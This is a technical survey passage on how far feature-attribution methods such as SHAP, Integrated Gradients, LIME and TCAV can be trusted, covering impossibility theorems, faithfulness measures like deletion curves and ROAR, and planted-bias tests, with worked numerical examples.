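The proof rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which is nearly always true in practice. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition. Linear models do not, and a user can generally work out their slope from an attribution and the baseline.

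### Why the theorem holds

The proof builds two models that behave differently near $x$ but have the same attribution. In an example with one feature, the input value is 5, the user asks about values between 4 and 6, and the baseline is the single value 0. Straight lines join the points in this table.

| Value of the feature | 0 (baseline) | 4 | 5 (the input) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
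| Output of model B | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Model A's output rises throughout the neighbourhood and model B's falls, but the completeness axiom requires the attribution to be 0 − (−2) = 2 for both. So any rule the user applies rejects "rising" with the same probability $r$ in both cases. Specificity is at most $1-r$, because of model A, and sensitivity is at most $r$, because of model B.

Changing the output at the baseline to −7 would make both attributions 7 without changing the outputs in the neighbourhood. So a model's attribution and its local behaviour don't determine each other. If the baseline is a whole distribution, the proof adjusts the slope of the line outside the neighbourhood until the average over that distribution has the required value. For several features, it adds functions of this kind and uses linearity to treat each feature separately.

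The theorem shows that, for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart, two models can differ in exactly that respect and still have the same feature attributions. This is a stronger result than the fact that any summary of a complicated model will be the same for some pair of different models.

### A curve whose slope and attribution disagree

The same thing happens in models much simpler than a neural network. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline that has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The output at $x = 1$ is $a - 1$ and the average output on the baseline is $0.6a$, so every complete method gives the attribution $0.4a - 1$. The slope at $x = 1$ is $2a - 1$.

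| $a$ | Attribution | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.6 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +3 |
| 2.5 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | +0.2 | +5 |

The signs disagree whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5. At $a = 2.5$ the attribution is zero, but the output is rising steeply. Someone who interpreted this attribution the way Liu and colleagues interpreted theirs would conclude that the feature has no effect.

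The attribution still correctly compares the model's output with its average over the baseline inputs. Suppose that half the baseline inputs are at 0.775 and half at −0.775. When $a = 1$, the outputs for these inputs are about −0.17 and 1.37, which average 0.6. The output at $x = 1$ is 0, which is 0.6 below that average. But the comparison depends mostly on the model's outputs for negative values, which are irrelevant to someone deciding whether to increase $x$ a little.

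### Do the worst cases matter?

One could object that trained networks may be nothing like the models in the proof. Ordinary training might never produce model B, even though a network could represent it, and a rule that fails on a few strange models may still work on the rest.

Bilodeau and colleagues have two replies, the first of which is a proposition about averages. If $a$ in the curve above is drawn from a standard normal distribution, it falls between 0.5 and 2.5 about 30% of the time, so a user who infers the slope's direction from the attribution's sign is wrong in about 30% of cases. More generally, for $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $n \ge 2$, the proposition gives an error rate between 25% and 50% when the baseline average of $X^n$ is between 0.5 and 1.

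The proof also assumes the baseline has mean zero, a condition missing from the proposition, and this makes a large difference. If the baseline is the single value 0.8, the attribution for $n = 2$ is $0.36a - 0.2$, which changes sign at $a = 0.56$, and the signs disagree in only about 2% of draws. A nearby baseline works much better here because the difference between the outputs at 1 and 0.8 is close to a local slope.

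They also replied with experiments on five tabular datasets (covering wines, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples. They then made 20 copies of each example, shifting one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the true effect on the output.

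For recourse, the correct answer was whether the output was higher on average when the feature increased than when it decreased. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied by more than a threshold, set at the 80th percentile of the variation seen on 100 other examples. They tried 40 cut-offs for turning attributions into answers and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

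SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always performed close to chance. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they also failed in many cases. On images, every method performed close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

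The recourse results are weaker evidence than they appear. The experiment used a rule that predicts increasing a feature will help if its attribution exceeds the cut-off. Suppose a model adds two points for each unit of income. An applicant one unit below the baseline average gets an income attribution of −2, although more income would help them. The rule therefore fails even on a linear model, where dividing the attribution by the applicant's difference from the baseline would give the correct slope. The experiment didn't test this correction, although the theorem also covers users who make it.

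The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which is the average value in the rescaled tabular data, than with a baseline that sets every feature to its minimum. No feature can be below its minimum, so the second baseline gives the correct sign for a linear model. The curve at $x = 1$ doesn't depend on this problem, because the input there is above the baseline average.

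The image results also have limits. The features were single pixels, and people seldom ask what happens if one pixel changes by 10%. For images, the SHAP software approximates the values by blocking out groups of pixels, so its failure may be partly due to the approximation. The experiments make it implausible that training a model reliably prevents these methods from failing, but they don't give an error rate that applies to other models and questions.

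### How simple a model has to be

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient can show whether an output responds to sufficiently small changes in a feature, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee. How small the changes must be depends on the model. If the user sets the size of the change first, a model can be flat at $x$ but become steep just inside that distance, and the gradient at $x$ will not reflect the steep part.

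*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites the impossibility theorems as support for a broader conjecture that a model must already be simple if useful local explanations exist for all of its inputs. The paper starts with a set of functions that the model might be. Learning the model's output at one input rules out the functions with a different output there, and seeing the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation. The paper calls the explanation informative if this second step reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

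By this standard, a user learns nothing from gradients if the model could be any differentiable function, or from SHAP values if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP values become informative if the user knows that the trees are shallow. An explanation can also become informative if the developer vouches that it holds throughout a region instead of at one point.

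Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" without such assurances, and they doubt that these methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong in the everyday sense, because a gradient does give the slope at one point and rules out every function with a different slope there. It counts as uninformative because the remaining functions are as flexible as before, so the user can't infer what happens a short distance away. This limitation matters for recourse, which always involves moving some distance.

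### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model may not need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for the plainest approach, which is to try many inputs near $x$ and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the inputs, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ when $p$ features vary over a range $\delta$. The test samples $n$ random points and reports an effect if any of them shows one. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

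$$1 - \left(1 - \Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^p\right)^n.$$

In their example, the test is whether a 5% change in ten features, perhaps the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by 1%, with $L = 1$. They estimate that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, and the formula gives about 22,000. The test needs only five evaluations for one feature but about 200 million for 20. With other ways of choosing the points, the number of evaluations also grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

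The formula can underestimate the number of evaluations needed, because it assumes that the responsive points lie well inside the region. If they lie in a corner, each random sample is $2^{10}$ times less likely to hit them, and the number of evaluations in the example rises to over 20 million. A regular grid avoids this problem. Trying every combination of three evenly spaced values of each feature takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ evaluations and puts every point within 0.0084 of a tested one in every feature, so the grid is certain to detect an effect of 0.01.

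Many real questions take far fewer model evaluations to answer. If the lender's auditor already suspects attribute B, the auditor can run the model with and without B on each of the 40 applicants who have it. Those 80 evaluations would show exactly how many decisions depend on B.

### Attributions as approximations

The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but an attribution can still be an accurate description of the model on some set of inputs. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, worked out which set for eight common methods. They showed that each one fits a linear model $g$ to the black box by minimising

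$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is random noise that alters the input $x$. The methods differ only in the distribution of the noise, $\mathcal{Z}$, and in the loss, $\ell$.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x$ plus vanishingly small noise | The black box's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus normally distributed noise | The black box's slopes |
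| Integrated Gradients | Points on the line from zero to $x$ | The black box's slopes |
| LIME | $x$ with random features switched off | The black box's outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with different weights | The black box's outputs |

This helps explain the failures above. Integrated Gradients matches the model along a line on which all the features change together, but a person seeking recourse usually wants to change one feature and keep the rest fixed, which immediately takes them off that line.

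Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve against the black box over all inputs. Then a linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a loss of at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. No linear model can keep its loss below $d$ everywhere, so one can choose a neighbourhood containing a point where the explanation's loss is at least $d$. For example, the best straight-line approximation to $x^2$ between 0 and 1 is off by at most 1/8. The flat line $g(x) = 0$ is very accurate near 0 but off by 1 at $x = 1$.

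The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is more damaging than this theorem because it concerns failures inside the region the user asked about, whereas the failure in this theorem might occur somewhere nobody cares about. Han and colleagues' practical advice to choose the neighbourhood first still holds, because there is no best explanation until the neighbourhood is chosen. They propose, as a minimum requirement, that if the black box is linear, a method should recover it exactly under some setting of the noise.

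### A task as a distribution of queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this idea from neighbourhoods of inputs to questions of any kind about a model. An interpretability task, in this definition, has three parts: a distribution $\mu$ of queries, a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations and a measure $D$ of error. (This $\mu$ is unrelated to the baseline.) A query is any well-defined question about the model, including what it would output if someone forced a part of it to take a particular value. If $q(f)$ is the true answer and $S_e(q)$ is the answer derived from explanation $e$, the explanation's score is its average error,

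$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(f), S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Completeness to the model and completeness on a task then differ only in the queries. For fidelity, the queries are requests for the model's output on a sample of ordinary inputs, so the average error is one minus the fidelity, while for a task they are the questions that the task requires.

The lender's model, which refuses everyone with attribute B and otherwise decides by income, illustrates the effect of this choice. Suppose again that an explanation may use only one condition.

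| Explanation | Error on "What does the model decide?" (1,000 applicants) | Error on "Would removing B change the decision?" (40 applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is high enough | 3% | 75% |
| Refuse everyone with B and approve the rest | 24% | 25% |

The income rule implies that removing B never changes anything, which is wrong for 30 of the 40 applicants. The rule about B implies that removing B always does, which is wrong for 10. If all the queries are about ordinary decisions, the income rule scores much higher. The two rules score equally when just under 30% of the queries are about removing B, and the rule about B scores higher when the share is larger, even though the model and the explanations stay the same.

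The definition in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes studies of usability, where the target is what people understand, so it can't show whether an explanation helps a doctor make a better decision. It also leaves the choice of $\mu$ to the researcher, who could pick the queries on which a favourite explanation does best. To address this, the paper requires researchers to report their choice.

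### When several explanations fit equally well

More than one explanation can answer every query correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues found that many models can share one attribution, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the reverse, where one model has many explanations. In its smallest example, two internal units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "The output follows A" and "the output follows B" both predict the output perfectly. They are also the same length, so preferring the shorter explanation doesn't help. But if A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, and the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Only the explanation that includes both units stays correct under interventions of this kind.

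The paper calls a task identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. If some explanation answers everything correctly, adding queries can only reduce the number of explanations that tie for the lowest error, and removing queries can only increase it. A narrow task may therefore be exactly what the user needs, but success on it rules out fewer competing explanations of how the model works.

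A good score can also be weak evidence of what the model has learned. The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The equivalent test for a neural network is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights.

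In one such test, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal activity of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a test on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already present in the words and survived passing through random layers. Evaluations by task need the same comparison, since a method can look useful on a benchmark that a random network would also pass.

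The paper is less careful in summarizing Bilodeau and colleagues. It says they showed that no attribution method has the properties people want across broad classes of models, but their theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, which excludes the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad.

### Asking more of the completeness axiom

The completeness axiom requires only that an attribution's values sum to the difference between the model's output on the whole input and its output on the baseline. Many attributions satisfy it exactly, including useless ones. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that one can give every pixel of a picture the same importance and rescale the values to the right total.

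Their method asks the same question about many parts of the picture. It covers random patches with black, records the model's response to what remains visible (the class probability minus that for an entirely black picture), and compares this with the sum of the attributions of the visible pixels. The difference is the completeness gap. If $m$ marks the $|m|$ visible pixels, $r(x^m)$ is the response and $a$ is the attribution map, the method adjusts $a$ to reduce the average of

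$$\frac{1}{|m|}\big(r(x^m) - a\cdot m\big)^2$$

over all the random coverings, with extra penalties that favour smooth and sparse maps. In their illustration, a model's response to an owl stays at 0.8 while different regions around the bird are covered. If the map has no negative values, only pixels visible in every version can then have any importance, and the owl is among them.

Closing every gap is usually impossible. Suppose a model's response is 0.8 when two patches are both visible and zero when either is covered. Each patch's attribution should then be zero, but the two should sum to 0.8. Ignoring the extra penalties, the best compromise gives each patch 0.2. SHAP would give each 0.4, which satisfies the axiom but overstates what either patch does without the other. The compromise violates the axiom, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it, but it may still answer a user's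 question incorrectly.

On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, using the DenseNet201 network, the new method did better than Integrated Gradients on standard tests that hide or reveal pixels in order of importance. Those tests resemble the way the method builds its maps, so they favour it. Better evidence comes from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures for which researchers can estimate the importance of each body part by removing it. With ResNet50, the method scored 0.78 there, against 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.73 for the best of the other methods. With a newer type of network, it scored 0.88 and the next-best methods scored 0.87. On overlap with object outlines drawn by people, it scored 0.56 and another method, DIX, scored 0.66. But a model may recognise an object from only part of it, so a map that better matches the whole outline isn't necessarily more faithful to the model.

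## Tests against quantities that can be measured directly

Heat maps and similar explanations make no predictions to compare with the model's, so researchers score them on substitute tasks, as Gilpin and colleagues suggested. Researchers can also test an explainer on a model they built, so that they know the correct explanation. In both cases, a high score is evidence only about the quantity measured, and poor explanations can score highly on several popular measures.

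### Hiding one part at a time

Occlusion means hiding part of an input and recording how much the model's output changes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set one feature at a time to zero. If $f$ is the model's output for one class and $x_{[x_i=0]}$ is the input without feature $i$, the effect of that feature is

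$$f(x) - f(x_{[x_i=0]}).$$

Measuring the effect of hiding each feature is slow because every feature needs its own run of the model. If a faster method's map correlates well with the measured effects, users can use the map to predict what hiding each feature would do.

The map may still poorly predict the effect of hiding several parts together. Suppose a model's response is 0.8 if at least one of two pixels is visible. Hiding either pixel alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives each pixel an effect of zero, although hiding both removes the whole response. The size of the hidden part therefore matters. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject.

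Ancona and colleagues proposed a more general test called Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, the attributions sum to the change in output when those features are set to zero. This is the occlusion test when $n=1$ and the completeness axiom when $n$ is the total number of features. They proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, so they measured how close each method comes. For a thousand inputs from each dataset, they drew 100 random sets of features of each size and correlated the summed attributions with the changes in output.

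One-feature occlusion was best at finding the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets of features grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and similar methods for the joint effects of many features. On a shallow network that classifies film reviews, all the methods did equally well because the network was nearly linear. Gilpin and colleagues cite this study for using occlusion as the ground truth, which is accurate only for sets of one feature, since one-feature occlusion was one of the methods being tested on larger sets.

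### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows the model's output as the researcher hides more and more features, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

The best method can depend on how many features the researcher removes. In Ancona and colleagues' example of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest reduced the output fastest at first. After about 20 pixels, removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect.

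For text, DeYoung and colleagues defined two one-step measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output falls when the researcher deletes the selected words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when the researcher keeps only those words, and lower is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

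Suppose a model gives an empty film review a 50% chance of being negative. It adds 40 points if the review contains "awful", "terrible" or both, and five points if it contains "slow". A review with all three words therefore gets 95%. An explanation may select only one word.

| Selected word | Output with only this word | Output without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
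|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 0 points |
| "slow" | 55% | 90% | 40 points | 5 points |

Sufficiency favours "awful", which nearly produces the output by itself. Comprehensiveness favours "slow", because "terrible" makes up for the loss of "awful".

A larger problem is that hiding features creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still held most of the information. A steep deletion curve can therefore result from the unfamiliar inputs, even if the ranking of features is no better than random.

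### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues retrain the network after every removal, a method they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explainer, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train five new networks from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They also rank pixels at random and with an edge-detecting filter. Neither ranking uses the model, so an explainer should beat both.

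In a test of 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified gradient) did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of many noisy estimates, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single estimate.

A large fall in accuracy after retraining shows that the removed pixels held information about the label that the remaining pixels could not replace. This fall is weaker evidence about the original network, because the retrained networks may use different features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to a particular prediction.

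Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depend on the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones at the top, and removed them from the top down. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR, the method with retraining, gave a correct assessment of the ranking.

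However, their formula adds noise from a common source to all 16 features, and the best linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it, so the original model did depend on them. When those 12 were removed, a retrained model could cancel the noise using the other four. ROAR correctly identified where the data held information about the label, but the test without retraining was a better guide to what the original model used.

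ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) compared ordinary maps with blurred versions on three image datasets. Gaussian blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and max-pooling, which spreads the highest value in each small area, improved it in 74. Neither operation can add information about the model. Blurred maps probably score better because they remove whole regions, leaving fewer neighbouring pixels from which the retrained network can reconstruct what is missing. A good map can also score badly, because the shape of the removed area may reveal the object to the retrained network.

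### Image units against labelled concepts

Explanations of single units inside a network need a different measurement. Network Dissection, which Gilpin and colleagues describe, tests how well each unit locates visual concepts such as objects, parts, textures and colours. The researcher runs the network on pictures in which people have outlined the concepts, and marks the area where the unit responds strongly. The score is the overlap between this area and the outlined area, divided by the total area the two cover. If a unit responds to 100 pixels, a lamp covers 80, and 60 are in both, the score is 60/120, or 0.5.

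A high score justifies calling the unit a lamp detector for pictures like those in the test. It doesn't show that the network uses the unit to identify bedrooms. To find that out, the researcher would have to switch the unit off and see whether the network's classifications change.

The score also depends on the labels. A unit that responds to something nobody outlined will look meaningless, and one that responds to bedside tables may score well for lamps if the two usually appear together. With hundreds of units and hundreds of concepts, some pairs will overlap by chance. A fair baseline is the best match for each unit in a network with random weights.

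### How much accuracy the concepts preserve

Several concepts may each be important and still leave out most of what the model uses. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019, usually cited by its 2020 publication date) propose a score for the whole set of concepts. They split the network $f$ at a chosen layer and call the part after that layer $h$. A concept is a direction in the layer's internal space. For each part of the input, such as an image patch or ten consecutive words, they compute how strongly the layer's activity points in each concept's direction and set weak values to zero. The resulting numbers are the concept scores, $v_c(x)$.

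They then train a small secondary network, $g$, to turn the concept scores back into activity that $h$ can process. The completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r},$$

where $y$ is the true label and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. The score is 0 if the concepts are no better than guessing and 1 if they preserve all the model's accuracy. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy from the concepts alone.

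The score reveals omissions that are easy to miss when judging concepts one at a time. Suppose a model's output is 1 when an odd number of its features are 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the output, so the completeness of the known features is zero. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out another case, with one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output. Before rescaling, the score is the success rate of someone who knows whether the concept is present and always guesses the output that is more common in that situation.

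A high score shows that the concept scores contain enough information to recover the label, but several things can inflate it. Yeh and colleagues' secondary network has 500 hidden units, so it can extract information that no person could read from the concepts. Each concept also has a separate score for each patch. With 49 patches, ten concepts give 490 numbers, so a short list of concepts may carry more information than it seems to. Yeh and colleagues also choose their concepts partly to maximise the same accuracy, which favours their method over others. The score of an equal number of random directions would be a useful baseline.

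The completeness formula also compares the concept-based predictions with the true labels instead of the model's outputs, so it measures accuracy, not fidelity. Completeness can be 1 even if the mistakes in these predictions are entirely different from the model's.

In its online catalogue of evaluation methods, the German research centre DFKI describes an alternative by Dasgupta and colleagues that needs no secondary network. The method finds other inputs with the same or a similar explanation and counts how many get the same output from the model.

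Yeh and colleagues also tested their concepts on artificial pictures in which five of 15 shapes determined the labels. People identified all five from the examples that the method produced, but only three to four from the examples of other methods. In the film-review experiment, they added text associated with each concept to the end of every test review. The model's average score was 0.516 before the additions, fell to 0.103 with the most negative concept and rose to 0.678 with the most positive. The completeness score alone doesn't establish that the concepts affect the model, and this result is better evidence that they do.

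### Replacing the weights with random ones

Maps that highlight an object's outline look convincing, but an edge filter can draw the same outline without any model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) therefore randomised a network's weights or its training labels and tested whether the explanations changed. They claimed that many maps from networks with random weights resembled those from trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation.

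*A Note about* (2018), a reply to their study, argues that for Integrated Gradients this result came from how they displayed the maps and computed the correlation. The reply claims only that the test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy. Part of the similarity may also come from the method's formula, which multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so two maps of a white digit on a black background will agree over most of the picture.

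If a method's maps don't change when the network's weights change, the method doesn't explain what the network learned. Passing this test proves much less, because an incorrect map can also change with the weights.

### Models with known feature effects

When researchers build the model themselves, they can compare an explanation with how the model actually works. DFKI lists linear regressions, decision trees, sums of feature effects and small networks with hand-set weights among the models researchers use. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used sums of effects, in which each term contributes a known amount to the output. When a term involves several features, for example income and age, they add the contributions the explainer assigns to those features and compare the total with the term's true contribution.

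One study generated 2,000 artificial models and tested LIME, SHAP and three other explainers on them. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder models, which is the only reason it appeared to improve with more features.

They also trained additive models on real data. The errors below are cosine distances, which are zero when the explanation's numbers are in the right proportions. The last column is the rank correlation, across explainers, between how correct the contributions are and how closely they add up to the model's output.

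| Data | Type of model | LIME error | SHAP error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.995 |
| Boston house prices | Neural networks | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.351 |
| COMPAS | Smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| COMPAS | Neural networks | 0.062 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| FICO credit data | Smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.200 |
| FICO credit data | Neural networks | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.800 |
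| MNIST digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.410 |

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that an explainer can predict the output accurately without attributing it to the right features. The correlations are weak evidence by themselves, since those for COMPAS and FICO are based on only four explainers.

SHAP's near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because, as the previous section showed, the completeness and linearity axioms force SHAP to credit each separate term with that term's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so exact SHAP values would have no error. For SHAP, the test therefore mainly measures how closely the software approximates those exact values. A good score doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, which concerns what happens when a feature changes.

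If all the features interact in one term, their method of grouping features leaves only a single sum to compare, and any attribution that satisfies the completeness axiom gets that sum right. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, had added a separate score that falls when the explainer's groups of features differ from the model's.

Guidotti (2021) also generated artificial models, but for tabular data he used the gradient as the true explanation. Stefanowski reports that in these experiments feature-importance explainers overlooked some relevant features and gave others the wrong weights. Carmichael and Scheirer object that a feature's gradient and its contribution can have opposite signs, as they did for the curve in the previous section. They test explainers against the contribution instead, so an explainer that correctly reported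 contributions would pass their test and fail Guidotti's, and vice versa for gradients.

### Do the measures agree?

*Unifying VXAI* sorts the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups. Earlier, Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness measures correlate weakly with each other. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett's team often saw one measure rank a method highest and another rank it lowest.

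Recent results are more mixed. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, compared how different measures rank explanation methods. Five measures, including sufficiency and the area above the deletion curve, agreed strongly. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with those five (about 0.5 to 0.65). Infidelity, the average squared error when attributions are used to predict the effect of random changes to the input, was unrelated to the rest. The five that agreed strongly all involve hiding features, so they may share errors.

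*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from the explanation and tests it on new data instead of relying on the usual substitutes. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, its rankings of four explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.452 with those from faithfulness correlation, a measure that hides random groups of features, and 0.433 with those from infidelity. The measures partly agree, but someone choosing an explanation method could easily get a different answer from each.

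*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that, when the correct explanations are not known, such measures give only a rough ranking of methods and cannot show how good any of them is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This makes it harder to pick only a flattering measure, but an average over measures of different properties would be hard to interpret.

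### Choosing the substitute

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements to three choices: what the explanation is supposed to show about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to it, and how to combine the results. They think researchers should justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. The substitute must therefore measure the property that users will take the explanation to describe.

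Ancona and colleagues give an example in which ranking inputs by contribution gives the opposite order from ranking them by slope. A model predicts an investor's capital after ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000. The first investment accounts for most of the capital, but an extra dollar would earn more in the second, because its slope is 10 instead of 1.05. Setting each investment to zero would confirm the contributions and make the slopes look wrong. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities have different units, since a slope is measured in output per unit of input and a contribution is measured in output.

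| What the user wants to know | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| What happens if one feature changes slightly | Change that feature slightly and run the model |
| How much each feature contributed compared with a baseline | Replace features with that baseline, singly and in groups |
| Which features hold information about the label | Remove them and retrain |
| What a unit responds to | Compare its responses with labelled regions |
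| Whether a set of concepts omits something the model needs | Recover the model's outputs from the concepts, with random directions as a baseline |
| Whether the model uses a unit or concept | Change it inside the model and see whether the output changes |

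## Experiments with planted biases and hidden rules

Researchers can plant a bias in an ordinary neural network so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They train the network on data in which some pattern, such as a caption or a background, correlates with the label, and then test whether an explanation shows that the network relies on the pattern. Gilpin and colleagues include this bias-detection test in their list of evaluations.

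Training a network on a pattern doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Before testing any explanation, the researcher therefore has to check whether it does, usually by removing the pattern from the inputs or by showing the pattern alone.

### Captioned pictures and concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, planted captions to test a method that explains a network through concepts instead of pixels. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. The method runs both sets through the network, records the activity in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's examples.

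Let $f_l(x)$ be the layer's activity for picture $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns that activity into a score for class $k$. The network's sensitivity to the concept is the slope of the score in the concept's direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v.$$

The TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of a class's pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard a concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. The score ignores the size of the effect. A concept that raises the zebra score by a negligible amount in every picture gets 1, while one that raises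 it a lot in 60% of pictures and lowers it in the rest gets 0.6.

For the planted test, they wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on these pictures, varying the chance that a caption was replaced by a random word. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could recognise the object itself, and if it fell, the network had depended on the caption.

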